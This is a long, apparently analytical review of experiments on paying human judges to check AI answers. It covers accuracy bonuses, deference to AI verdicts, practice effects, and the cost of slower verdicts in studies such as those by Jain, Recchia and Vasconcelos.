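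Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot with flat pay and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus. The pilot is cheap and worth doing, but the plot can mislead because it compares different people. Conscientious workers may be both slow and accurate, so quality can rise with time on the plot even if giving a careless worker more time would achieve nothing. Weak workers may take the longest because they are struggling, which can hide that everyone would do better with more time. Judging AI answers seems especially prone to the second problem, since an expert may immediately see an error that a novice spends ten minutes failing to find. Randomly assigning people different amounts of time would show more reliably whether extra time improves quality.

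### Changes in time without matching changes in accuracy

Pay can change how fast people work without having a similar effect on their accuracy. Mao and colleagues had 356 Mechanical Turk workers search graphs of starlight for the brief dips that occur when a planet passes in front of its star. The workers marked each dip with a box, and the researchers added artificial dips to some graphs so they could score the results. They paid one group 3.31 cents per graph, another 8 cents per minute and a third 1.97 cents per box. None of the payments depended on accuracy, and all three groups earned between $4.80 and $5.60 an hour.

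| Payment | Time per graph | Share of real dips found | Share of boxes that marked a real dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 s | 45.4% | 66.0% |
| Per minute | 35 s | 49.7% | 71.3% |
| Per box | 28 s | 48.5% | 63.5% |

Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, and each graph cost the researchers about 40% more. But they found about four percentage points more of the dips and made fewer false marks. The software limited how much they could earn by doing nothing, because it ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Workers paid by the box drew about 40% more boxes per graph than the others, and more of their boxes were wrong. A judge paid a bonus for each error they report in an AI's answer might likewise report errors that aren't there.

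In the experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, the groups that spent longer did worse. Workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs containing between 1 and 14 faces. The researchers scored each photograph out of 100 for how closely the boxes matched the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. Pay averaged 4 cents per face in every version of the experiment. As the number of faces rose, quality fell and workers spent less time on each face.

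Workers scored lower and took longer when their pay matched the amount of work more closely, contrary to what Hettiachchi and colleagues had expected. In the baseline, workers got 16 cents for any photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for any with more. They scored 73.7 and took about 183 seconds per photograph. When the researchers paid 4 cents per face, the score was 69.1 and the time was 227 seconds. When they advertised 4 cents per photograph and promised a bonus afterwards for each additional face that workers boxed correctly, the score was 59.5 and the time was 243 seconds. The researchers think workers were unwilling to do much work when the advertised price was low and the rest of the pay was not guaranteed.

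A form of feedback called visible gold did help. About one photograph in five was a test with a known answer, and after submitting their boxes workers saw the correct ones, their score and any faces they had missed. The average score rose to 75.5, and workers took only 168 seconds. They had learned from the feedback what a good box looked like, which they couldn't learn from extra money alone. It made no significant difference whether the researchers backed up the tests with a bonus for accurate work or a warning about inaccurate work.

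A more elaborate version reached 79.3 in the same time. It combined a running score, several levels of bonus, extra tests for people who were doing badly and exclusion for those who failed three in a row, so it is hard to tell how much of that score came from better work and how much from removing the worst workers. Each version was also done by different people, with only 24 in the baseline, so a few unusually careful or careless workers could have shifted any of the averages.

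People can also become faster without becoming less accurate. Hata and colleagues found that workers who checked question-and-answer pairs about images took 4.5 seconds per pair when they started and about 3.4 seconds once they were experienced, while their accuracy stayed at about 88 or 89%. It would have been wrong to treat their falling times as a sign of carelessness.

Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers do only enough to get their work accepted. They hired 1,134 people to check descriptions of images and placed three easy test questions in each batch. Some workers had to get 70% of recent test questions right to avoid rejection, and others 96%. In both groups, some workers could see their score and the threshold. Average scores were between 93% and 95% and did not differ significantly across the four conditions. Workers who knew they could pass with 70% did not relax, and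 the tougher standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

These test questions were deliberately obvious, so they would have missed a worker who was attentive but never looked closely. Hata and colleagues did find signs of satisficing in an earlier dataset of image descriptions, where about 7% of long-term workers kept writing the same few generic sentences. These sentences were true of almost any picture, so they counted as correct.

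### When a bonus should help a judge

The experiments suggest that a bonus will improve a judge's verdicts only if more effort would reveal the error, the judge knows how to use that effort, and the judge was not already trying about as hard as they could. The people transcribing accented speech probably could not have done better by listening longer. The people drawing boxes could improve, but they needed to see what they were getting wrong. The people checking image descriptions were already careful enough to score 94% on an easy test. Even when a bonus could help, it has to be large enough to pay for the extra work.

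Suppose an AI supports its answer with a quotation from a 5,000-word story, and a judge has to decide whether the quotation is genuine. If the judge can search the text, checking takes a few seconds and most people will probably do it without a bonus, so a bonus would mainly affect the few who would otherwise skip it. A judge with only a printed copy can still check by reading the story, but that takes 15 to 30 minutes, which is worth $3 to $6 to someone who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere. A 40-cent bonus would not cover that time, and giving the judge a search box would cost far less than raising the bonus. Neither a search box nor a larger bonus would help much with the harder question of whether a genuine quotation supports the answer.

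Verifying a step in a proof depends much more on training. An AI might divide both sides of an equation by x − y after assuming that x equals y, which means dividing by zero. Someone who has studied algebra can find the error by checking when the division is allowed. Without that training, a judge may look at the line for an hour and see nothing wrong, even when offered a bonus.

The trained judge's accuracy may also stay near 50% while they work through the step, then jump when they finish. Suppose the check takes four minutes and the judge values their time at $30 an hour, so the check costs them $2. A guess would be right half the time, so finishing the check raises their chance of earning the bonus by at most 50 percentage points, and the bonus would have to be at least $4 to make the check worthwhile. A $3 bonus might therefore produce no more checking than a $1 bonus, and a researcher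 who tried only those two amounts could wrongly conclude that money makes no difference.

A bonus is least likely to help when the claim comes from a field the judge doesn't know, such as a statement that two medicines are dangerous to take together. Without sources, the judge can look for contradictions and exaggerated language but will soon run out of things to check. With web access, more effort might settle the question if the judge knows what to search for and which websites to trust. Otherwise, a judge offered a bonus could search for longer and still reach the same verdict.

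Test questions with visible answers might not help as much here as they did with faces. A worker who learns to draw a box around one face can do the same for the next, but knowing the right answer about one pair of medicines is little help with another pair. The judge might at least learn how often the AI is wrong, or which kinds of source were reliable. A better source or some training would probably improve accuracy more than spending the same money on bonuses.

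### How studies of AI-assisted decisions pay people

Readers need to know what the researchers offered, what people had to do to earn it and how long they took to judge whether higher pay could have changed a published result. Many papers leave out some of this. Of the 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions reviewed by Kaur and colleagues, eight did not mention pay. The review covers studies published up to November 2023 that used crowd workers, so reporting practices may have changed since then or may differ among teams that use their own staff.

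Researchers who gave a reason for their incentives mostly wanted to make the experiment more like a real decision with something at stake. A few justified the amounts by citing a minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate, which suggests that the pay is fair but not that it is enough to make people check carefully. In one of the more informative cases, researchers set the payment at $17 after finding in a pilot that the task took about an hour.

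Only five of the papers discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants. In one of these, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the most thorough half of participants, then paid it to everyone. The payments were the same as if the researchers had offered everyone a flat $2, but participants worked believing they were competing for the bonus. A paper that reports only the amount paid can therefore mislead readers about the incentive.

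Psychology papers also often omit details about pay. Schoenegger and Verheyen looked at papers published in the journal *Experimental Psychology* between 2019 and 2021. Of the papers that mentioned paying participants, 31% did not give the amount, and only 21% related the payment to the time spent.

A few studies in the review by Kaur and colleagues varied the incentive. In one, rewards affected how often people relied too heavily on the AI. In another, the amount at stake did not affect how much people trusted the AI's predictions, though the researchers tried only a narrow range of stakes. The two results are compatible, because a person can trust an AI as much as before and still check its answers more often when a mistake costs more.

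## Accuracy bonuses for people fact-checking AI answers

Very few researchers have varied the pay of people who check AI answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did so as a side experiment in a larger study at Google DeepMind. Their judges earned an hourly wage for deciding whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate, and some could double it by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. The judges offered this bonus seemed to work more slowly than the others but were about as accurate overall.

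### Sentences from Gemini answers

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the truth. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, might be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The judges, recruited on Prolific, could search the web before choosing a label such as "accurate", "disputed" or "unsupported". The researchers marked "can't confidently assess" as wrong and counted every other label except "accurate" as "inaccurate".

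Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

Over the whole set, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time and the judges' 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers proposed accepting the AI's confident verdicts and sending the rest to people. The bonus results are for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

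In a second wave of experiments, the researchers split the judges into ten non-overlapping groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI fact-checker's output. Unaided judges got 67.3% of the 280 sentences right. Judges who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations got 73.3%, the only clear improvement.

Judges who saw the evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdict were right 69.8% of the time, rising to 86% when the AI's verdict was right. These averages imply that they were right only about 45% of the time when the verdict was wrong, compared with 61.4% for unaided judges.

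### Double pay for 80% accuracy

Jain and colleagues repeated three of these set-ups with new judges and a bonus. Anyone who gave at least six verdicts and got at least 80% of them right received extra pay equal to their hourly rate.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus | 95% interval for the effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% | −3 to +8 points |
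| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% | −7 to +4 points |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower | −8 to +4 points |

None of the three differences was statistically significant. The two assisted groups with a bonus also worked a week later than the others, so their results could reflect a difference between the weeks as well as the effect of the bonus.

Jain and colleagues do not report the intervals in the last column, which are rough calculations from their published results. For unaided judges, they estimated that the bonus raised the log-odds of a correct verdict (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong) by 0.132, with a standard error of 0.128. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.12 to +0.38. For a judge who starts at 67.3% accuracy, this corresponds to between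 64.6% and 75.1% with the bonus.

The result is therefore evidence against a gain of ten points or more, but it is compatible with a gain of five or six. An experiment with this standard error would detect a true gain of about seven points 80% of the time, and a gain of four points only about 30% of the time. The experiment also can't establish that showing judges the evidence helps more than offering them a bonus, since the six-point gain from the evidence lies inside the interval for the bonus's effect.

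One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy without a bonus as 69.3%, which would turn the small gain into a small loss. The 67.3% in the text is more likely to be correct, because it fits the separate results for sentences the AI got right and sentences it got wrong.

The judges without a bonus may already have been trying fairly hard. In a tutorial, the researchers explained why it matters to catch false statements by AI models and asked everyone to spend more time on fewer sentences. Hourly pay also gave judges no reason to hurry. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a bonus to encouragement and hourly pay. The same bonus might have a larger effect on judges who were paid per item and rushing.

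Showing judges the evidence raised their accuracy by 6.0 points without the bonus and by 3.5 points when everyone could earn one. Only the first gain was statistically significant, so Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of the AI's help. The data don't support a claim that strong, because the 2.5-point difference between the gains could easily be chance.

### Harder sentences and wrong AI verdicts

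The bonus may have helped unaided judges on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. Their accuracy on these was 61.4% without the bonus and 67.1% with it, a barely statistically significant difference (p = .049). These judges never saw the AI's verdicts, so the bonus couldn't have made them more sceptical of the AI. Jain and colleagues suggest that the bonus helped on harder items, since unaided judges also found these sentences more difficult.

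This result is weak evidence that the bonus worked, because it was one of eight comparisons in the analysis. If the bonus had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would come out this strong about a third of the time. The published averages also imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell by about a point. Still, extra effort would plausibly matter most where a quick search isn't enough, and the result is a good reason to run a larger experiment on hard items.

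The bonus did not stop people from following wrong AI verdicts. Among judges who could earn it, those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did much worse than unaided judges when the verdict was wrong. If anything, the gap was wider than without the bonus. Jain and colleagues had expected the bonus to reduce overreliance because higher rewards had done so in an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

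### The odds of earning the bonus

Judges in the second wave averaged about 14 verdicts an hour. To get at least 80% of 14 verdicts right, a judge needs 12, which is really 86%. If each verdict has a 67% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting 12 or more is

91 × 0.67¹² × 0.33² + 14 × 0.67¹³ × 0.33 + 0.67¹⁴ ≈ 0.11

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly 12, 13 and 14 right. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of verdicts and other levels of accuracy.

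| Verdicts given | Correct verdicts needed | Chance of bonus at 67% accuracy | At 70% accuracy | At 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 36% | 42% | 66% |
| 10 | 8 | 31% | 38% | 68% |
| 14 | 12 | 11% | 16% | 45% |
| 15 | 12 | 22% | 30% | 65% |

A judge who gives 14 verdicts and improves their accuracy from 67% to 70% raises their chance of the bonus by five percentage points. On average, that is worth 5% of an hour's pay, or about three minutes' wages. If an hour of more careful checking feels like too much effort for that extra pay, the bonus is not worth pursuing. The average gain is much larger for a judge who can reach 80%, but few could do that on these sentences without practice or better tools.

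The same judge would gain far more by stopping after six verdicts, which raises the chance of the bonus from 11% to 36% with no improvement in accuracy, because a lucky score is more likely over fewer verdicts. Even a fifteenth verdict would double the chance, since 12 correct out of 15 exactly meets the 80% threshold. A judge paid by the hour could spread six verdicts over the hour and lose no wages.

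Nothing shows that any judge worked this out or acted on it. But the bonus seems to have slowed judges down, which could mean they checked more carefully, stretched out a few items, or both. Fixing the number of verdicts and paying for each correct one would have made the slowdown easier to interpret.

The chances in the table are approximate. Judges differ in skill, so more than 11% of a group that averages 67% accuracy would probably earn the bonus, mostly people who were already accurate. The judges also worked on 611 sentences, including 331 on which the AI was more confident, and they may have found those easier.

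An 80% threshold would be a worse incentive if judges could see the AI's verdicts on the full set of sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of those sentences, so a judge who copied 14 of its verdicts would earn the bonus about three times in four. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any pay based only on accuracy has to grow without limit to keep people checking as the AI's errors become rarer.

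### The cost of slower verdicts

Jain and colleagues report that the bonus seemed to add about the same amount of time per sentence no matter what help judges had. Every form of AI help also made judges slower. Search results on their own slowed them most, perhaps because there was a lot to read.

When judges are paid by the hour and slow down without becoming more accurate, the cost of each correct verdict rises in proportion to the extra time. Suppose they earn $12 an hour, an invented figure. At 14.2 verdicts an hour and 67.3% accuracy, each correct verdict costs $1.26. If judges slow to 12 verdicts an hour with no gain in accuracy, that rises to $1.49. Paying the bonus to the 19% of judges who would earn it by chance, on the same assumptions as before, brings the cost to $1.77.

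If a bonus slows judges down, it has to improve accuracy considerably to make up for the lost time. The observed rise from 67.3% to 68.9% would offset a slowdown of only 2.4%, even before counting the cost of the bonuses. Showing judges the evidence improved accuracy enough to offset a slowdown of about 9%, but judges took much longer with the evidence, so each correct verdict probably cost more there too. The extra cost may still be worthwhile when a wrong verdict is expensive.

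The extra time might also have led to an improvement in accuracy that the experiment was too small to detect. But if judges had to work more slowly to gain a point or two, a researcher who reported only the accuracy would make the bonus look harmless, even though it had slowed down the checking.

### Practice

In a third wave, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of judges, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Unaided judges got 82.7% of the full set right, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences, they got 74.1% right, up from 67.3% in the second wave. That rise of nearly seven points came without any bonus and was larger than the gain from either the bonus or the evidence.

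If practice caused the improvement, inexperience is a third possible explanation for a poor result, besides low effort and limited ability. Judges can improve as they learn which sources to trust and how to break a sentence into claims they can look up. Those in the second wave may have had little to gain from trying harder because they hadn't yet learned how to use the extra effort. So even if 67% was close to the best they could do that week, they might have done better with more practice.

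Jain and colleagues caution that the pool of judges had also changed. Some judges had gained experience from other teams' fact-checking tasks, and people could take part in more than one of the third-wave experiments. The researchers describe the third-wave judges as higher-performing, but that doesn't show how much any individual had improved. If weaker judges had lost interest and accurate ones had kept coming back, the average would have risen without anyone learning anything.

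The judges also seem to have slowed down. Their average time per sentence rose from 2.4 minutes in the first wave to 4.6 in the third. The third-wave figure exaggerates the change for unaided judges, because it includes three groups with AI help. Even so, some of the apparent gain from practice could come from the extra time. Following the same people across the waves, and recording both their speed and their accuracy, would help separate learning from changes in effort and in who took part.

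Pooling several judges' verdicts makes the improvement harder to measure. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict on each sentence, accuracy was 85.8% in the third wave. They give two figures for the first wave, 80.6% and 84.7%, so the improvement was either about five percentage points or about one.

Practice may also explain much of the apparent benefit of showing judges the AI's evidence, which was the study's main result. When the researchers accepted the AI's confident verdicts and sent the other sentences to unaided judges, 89.3% of the final verdicts were right, compared with 91.3% when the judges saw the AI's evidence. But the unaided verdicts came from the first wave, while the assisted ones came from a later experiment open to everyone who had taken part before. In the third wave, when both groups included experienced judges, the figures were 90.3% without the evidence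 and 90.5% with it.

By the third wave, some kinds of AI help had become harmful. Judges who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence got 70.0% of the hard sentences right, about four percentage points lower than judges working alone. The tool that works best for new judges may therefore not be the best one for experienced judges.

### Paying people not to accept the AI's answer

A bonus can also reward people for reaching their own answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with 180 people from Prolific. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 blurry, distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw an AI model's label and confidence, then either accepted the label or classified the image themselves.

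Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second group earned 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had classified the image themselves. The third group earned 3p for a correct answer, plus 6p for classifying an image themselves if the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| Bonus for classifying the image yourself | AI labels accepted | Images finished | Accuracy |
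|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 25.4 | 64.3% |
| 3p on every image | 13.0% | 26.9 | 63.2% |
| 6p when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 23.6 | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label but barely changed how often they were right. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as highly significant, but that is hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment. The third group was more accurate than the first by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5, well short of significance, but the published one is about 5. It is safer to treat the overall differences in accuracy as noise. Acceptance fell by more than 1.3 standard deviations in both bonus groups, which is too large a drop to dismiss in the same way.

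The most promising result came from the ten images on which people usually did better than the AI, where a bonus for independent work ought to help. The third group got 57.3% of these right, compared with 49.9% in the group with no bonus. This difference, a quarter of a standard deviation, is also too small to establish with 60 people per group.

Some people took the bonus without doing the work, since they could choose to classify an image themselves and then enter the label the AI had just shown them. Self-classified answers that matched the AI's label made up 45.4% of all answers in the group with a bonus on every image, and 17.3% in the group with no bonus. Many of these matches must have been honest agreement, because people who classify more images themselves will agree with the AI more often. But some participants wrote that they had chosen to classify images only to collect the extra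 money.

The bonuses made people look much more independent if the only measure was how often they accepted the AI's label. The group with the targeted bonus was also slightly slower and reported a heavier mental load. Its members averaged about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 in the group with no bonus. If judges' time were really that limited, the targeted bonus would have left the researchers with fewer correct answers.

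### Small stakes when the AI is always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that even small payments can improve accuracy. They asked people six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI model in the experiment nearly always got wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while others had nothing at stake. Everyone could decline to answer.

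In an experiment with 812 people, those who could ask the AI for advice got 10% of the questions right with no money at stake and 17% with money at stake. Those with money at stake also asked for advice slightly less often, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44. In the next experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. Stakes raised accuracy with AI advice from 11% to 16% and reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53. In a final experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14%.

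People without access to the AI did much better, getting about 28% right when nothing was at stake. Stakes raised this to 33% in the first of these experiments but made no difference in the second. The money therefore seems mainly to have made people follow bad advice less often. Even with money at stake, participants with access to the AI did worse than those without it.

Jain and colleagues could easily have missed gains of about this size, five to seven points, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The payments also differed, because each film answer could win or lose money, whereas one more correct fact-checking verdict would usually not decide whether a judge earned the bonus. Someone who doubted the AI's answer to a film question could improve their chances just by trusting their own memory, while a judge who doubted an AI verdict about a Gemini sentence usually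 had to find better evidence.

The conditions in the film experiments were the most favorable for stakes, because the AI was almost always wrong and ignoring it was almost always a good idea. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same loss of trust could have lowered accuracy. Money may not be enough even when the AI's advice is unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the problem.

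## Deferring to the AI as a way to save effort

A judge who can see the AI's answer can defer to it by submitting it without checking, which takes almost no effort. If the AI is usually right, a judge who defers still earns most of an accuracy bonus, so a bonus meant to pay for checking can reward agreement with the AI instead.

### When checking beats deference

Suppose the AI answers a two-option question correctly with probability m. A judge who always defers is also right with probability m. Another judge checks every answer, catches a wrong one with probability d and wrongly rejects a right one with probability f. Rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other option, so this judge's accuracy is

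m(1 − f) + (1 − m)d

Checking beats deference only if this is greater than m, which simplifies to

(1 − m)d > m·f

The left side is the share of all answers that the judge corrects, and the right side is the share that the judge changes from right to wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, d has to be more than 3f, so a judge who wrongly rejects 5% of right answers must catch more than 15% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, d has to be more than 19f, so the same judge must catch more than 95% of the wrong ones. A judge who wrongly rejects 6% of right answers cannot do better than deferring to the more accurate AI, even by catching every error.

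The table shows results for a judge who catches 60% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. The last column is instead for a judge who never makes a mistake but needs three minutes per answer and values their time at $12 an hour. Checking an answer costs that judge 60 cents of time and raises their chance of a bonus by only 1 − m.

| Accuracy of the AI, and of a judge who defers | Accuracy of the judge who checks | d must be more than | Bonus per correct answer that makes a perfect check worthwhile |
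|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | f | $1.20 |
| 75% | 82.5% | 3f | $2.40 |
| 95% | 88.5% | 19f | $12 |
| 99% | 89.7% | 99f | $60 |

The judge who checks is equally skilled in every row. Checking beats deferring by 7.5 points when the AI is right 75% of the time, but falls 6.5 points short when the AI is right 95% of the time. Accuracy pay therefore gives judges less reason to check a more accurate AI, because they have to be better at checking to gain anything from it, and even perfect checking gains them less. The rising bonuses in the last column are an example of the result that Yin, Su and Li proved.

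Paying judges for accuracy can also lead a careful judge to ignore real evidence. Suppose the judge notices a suspicious detail that appears in half of the AI's wrong answers and in one in 20 of its right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, only about a third of the answers with that detail are wrong. To earn the most, the judge should accept all of them. A record of yes-or-no verdicts will then not show that the judge suspected anything.

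Overall accuracy can hide this deference. When the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers scores 75%. So does a judge who catches 60% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of the right ones. Only the second judge's verdicts could help a developer train a better model, because that judge rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, while the first approves everything. Experiments in which judges see the AI's answer should therefore report the share of wrong answers judges catch separately from the share of right answers they reject.

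### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran an experiment in which people would have done better by copying the AI. Each of the 192 participants, recruited on Prolific, answered one two-option question on each of four subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for each option on their own. Then they questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without using the web, and answered again.

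The researchers had already asked the model all the questions directly, and it had answered 75% correctly. Each person got three questions that the model had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. The instructions said only that the assistant was right most of the time.

People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after using the model, significantly less than the model's 75%. But they did move strongly towards its answers, raising the probability they gave to its original answer from about 53% to 81%.

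The published counts allow a rough estimate of d and f. People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, so d was about 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which is f. At that rate of wrong rejections, they would have had to catch about 53% of the model's errors to be as accurate as if they had always deferred to it.

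Even 38% overstates how well they checked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct option in the chat, although its original answer had not. A few other people clicked the wrong option by mistake or found out nothing useful. In 40 cases, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. So questioning the model led people to the right answer on only about a fifth of the questions it had got wrong.

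Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before starting the chat. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others. This overall difference was not statistically significant, but those who read the arguments did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong.

It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from low effort. People spent about seven minutes on each question, although the instructions said more than ten would be fine and might well be necessary. Everyone received £18.16 for a session of about an hour, so working longer on a question earned them no extra money. Recchia and colleagues accept that the time may have been too short and that some people may not have been very committed. But seven minutes is far longer than anyone needs to copy an answer, and the researchers had replaced people who averaged less than two minutes.

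A bonus for each correct answer could have raised accuracy while making the checking worse. If the bonus had led everyone to copy the model's original answers, accuracy would have risen from 71% to 75%, but the share of errors caught would have fallen from 38% to zero.

### A £6 bonus that nobody earned

The experiment offered a £6 bonus that depended on a test of GPT-3.5 rather than on people's own answers. The researchers planned to show GPT-3.5 each person's conversations and tell it to imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 other questions. The person would receive the bonus if this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Everyone was eligible, but only half of the participants knew about the bonus. Knowing about it had no significant effect on people's accuracy, the probability they gave to the correct answer or how far they followed the model.

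This is a weak test of accuracy pay, because the bonus depended on how much a person's questioning helped another copy of the model, not on the person's own answers. Copying the model therefore gained them nothing towards the bonus, even if all four answers were right. People also could not tell whether their questioning would help, and would not find out for a month or two. Nobody earned the £6. The closest was a person whose unusually long conversations raised the model's accuracy to 84.9%, when 85% was required.

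The comparison group had an incentive too. The researchers promised everyone who met the same target a place in a pool of "super-contributors" who might be invited to later studies. The experiment therefore tested only whether £6 had an effect on top of that promise. It is weak evidence that paying for each correct answer would have no effect.

### $15 for each correct answer

A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues came closer to testing such a payment. They hired 106 freelancers through Upwork to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. The freelancers gave a first answer, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

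The first 67 people earned $17.50 per question. The researchers then decided that the incentives and instructions had not been good enough, so they changed the instructions and offered the remaining 39 people another $15 for each correct answer. Average accuracy stayed at 74% among people without the list and rose from 72% to 75% among people with it. These figures don't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the researchers did not assign it at random and changed the instructions at the same time.

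The deference inequality suggests that the bonus may have given most people little reason to research more carefully. Copying GPT-4 would have earned an average of $11.25 per question in bonuses, while someone who did the research and got 74% of the questions right would have averaged $11.10. The bonus rewarded research only for people who could get more than 75% right.

At least a few people could probably score above 75%. The researchers also recruited ten people who answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer held back people in the main experiment.

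Saving effort does not seem to explain everything that went wrong. People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn the bonus. If they had wanted only to save effort, they could have left their confidence unchanged. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and confirming those can make the whole answer look more reliable. Paying someone with this bias to search for longer might just make them more certain of the wrong answer.

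### Answering what you know and copying the rest

People can also beat an AI without checking any of its answers. Besides the story task, Bowman and colleagues gave their judges questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

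Their explanation is that people may have answered alone when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. The AI gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the others, the score is 79%, higher than either would get alone.

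That gain comes from the person's knowledge, and it shrinks as the AI learns the same things. If the AI got 98% right, the same strategy would score 98.8%. The person never finds an error in an answer they could not have given themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter published version of the paper, concludes that this strategy provides no meaningful oversight as models become more capable.

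The message counts are only indirect evidence that people used this strategy. Hard questions would lead to more messages and more mistakes even if everyone checked the AI carefully. The strategy also can't explain the gain in the story task, where people had no time to read the story and so could not already know the answers. In that task, the number of messages was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

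### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether checking an AI is worth the effort. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer with the help of its explanation, or accept the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces deference only if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier studies had found that explanations did not help, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

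The researchers tested this with mazes. People on Prolific had to decide which of four exits connected to the start, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Sometimes the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, whether they had looked for the mistake and missed it or had never looked.

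When the AI gave no explanation, people accepted more of its wrong suggestions on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on 10-by-10 mazes. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance on 50-by-50 mazes, which take much longer to solve.

People also accepted more wrong suggestions when the AI gave its path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", than when it highlighted the path. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time, and they did no better than people who got no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate may be low rather than zero.

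In the test of pay, 114 people solved the largest mazes. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate, with an estimated effect of 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If these figures are in log-odds, as they appear to be, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent per maze would have accepted about 28% at 50 cents. Highlighting the path had an effect of 2.47 on the same scale, over two and a half times as large.

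The bonuses are small enough that deferring to the AI can make financial sense. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking perfectly instead of deferring raises a judge's expected earnings by 20% of the bonus, which is 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, that justifies 30 seconds of checking at the higher rate and less than one second at the lower one.

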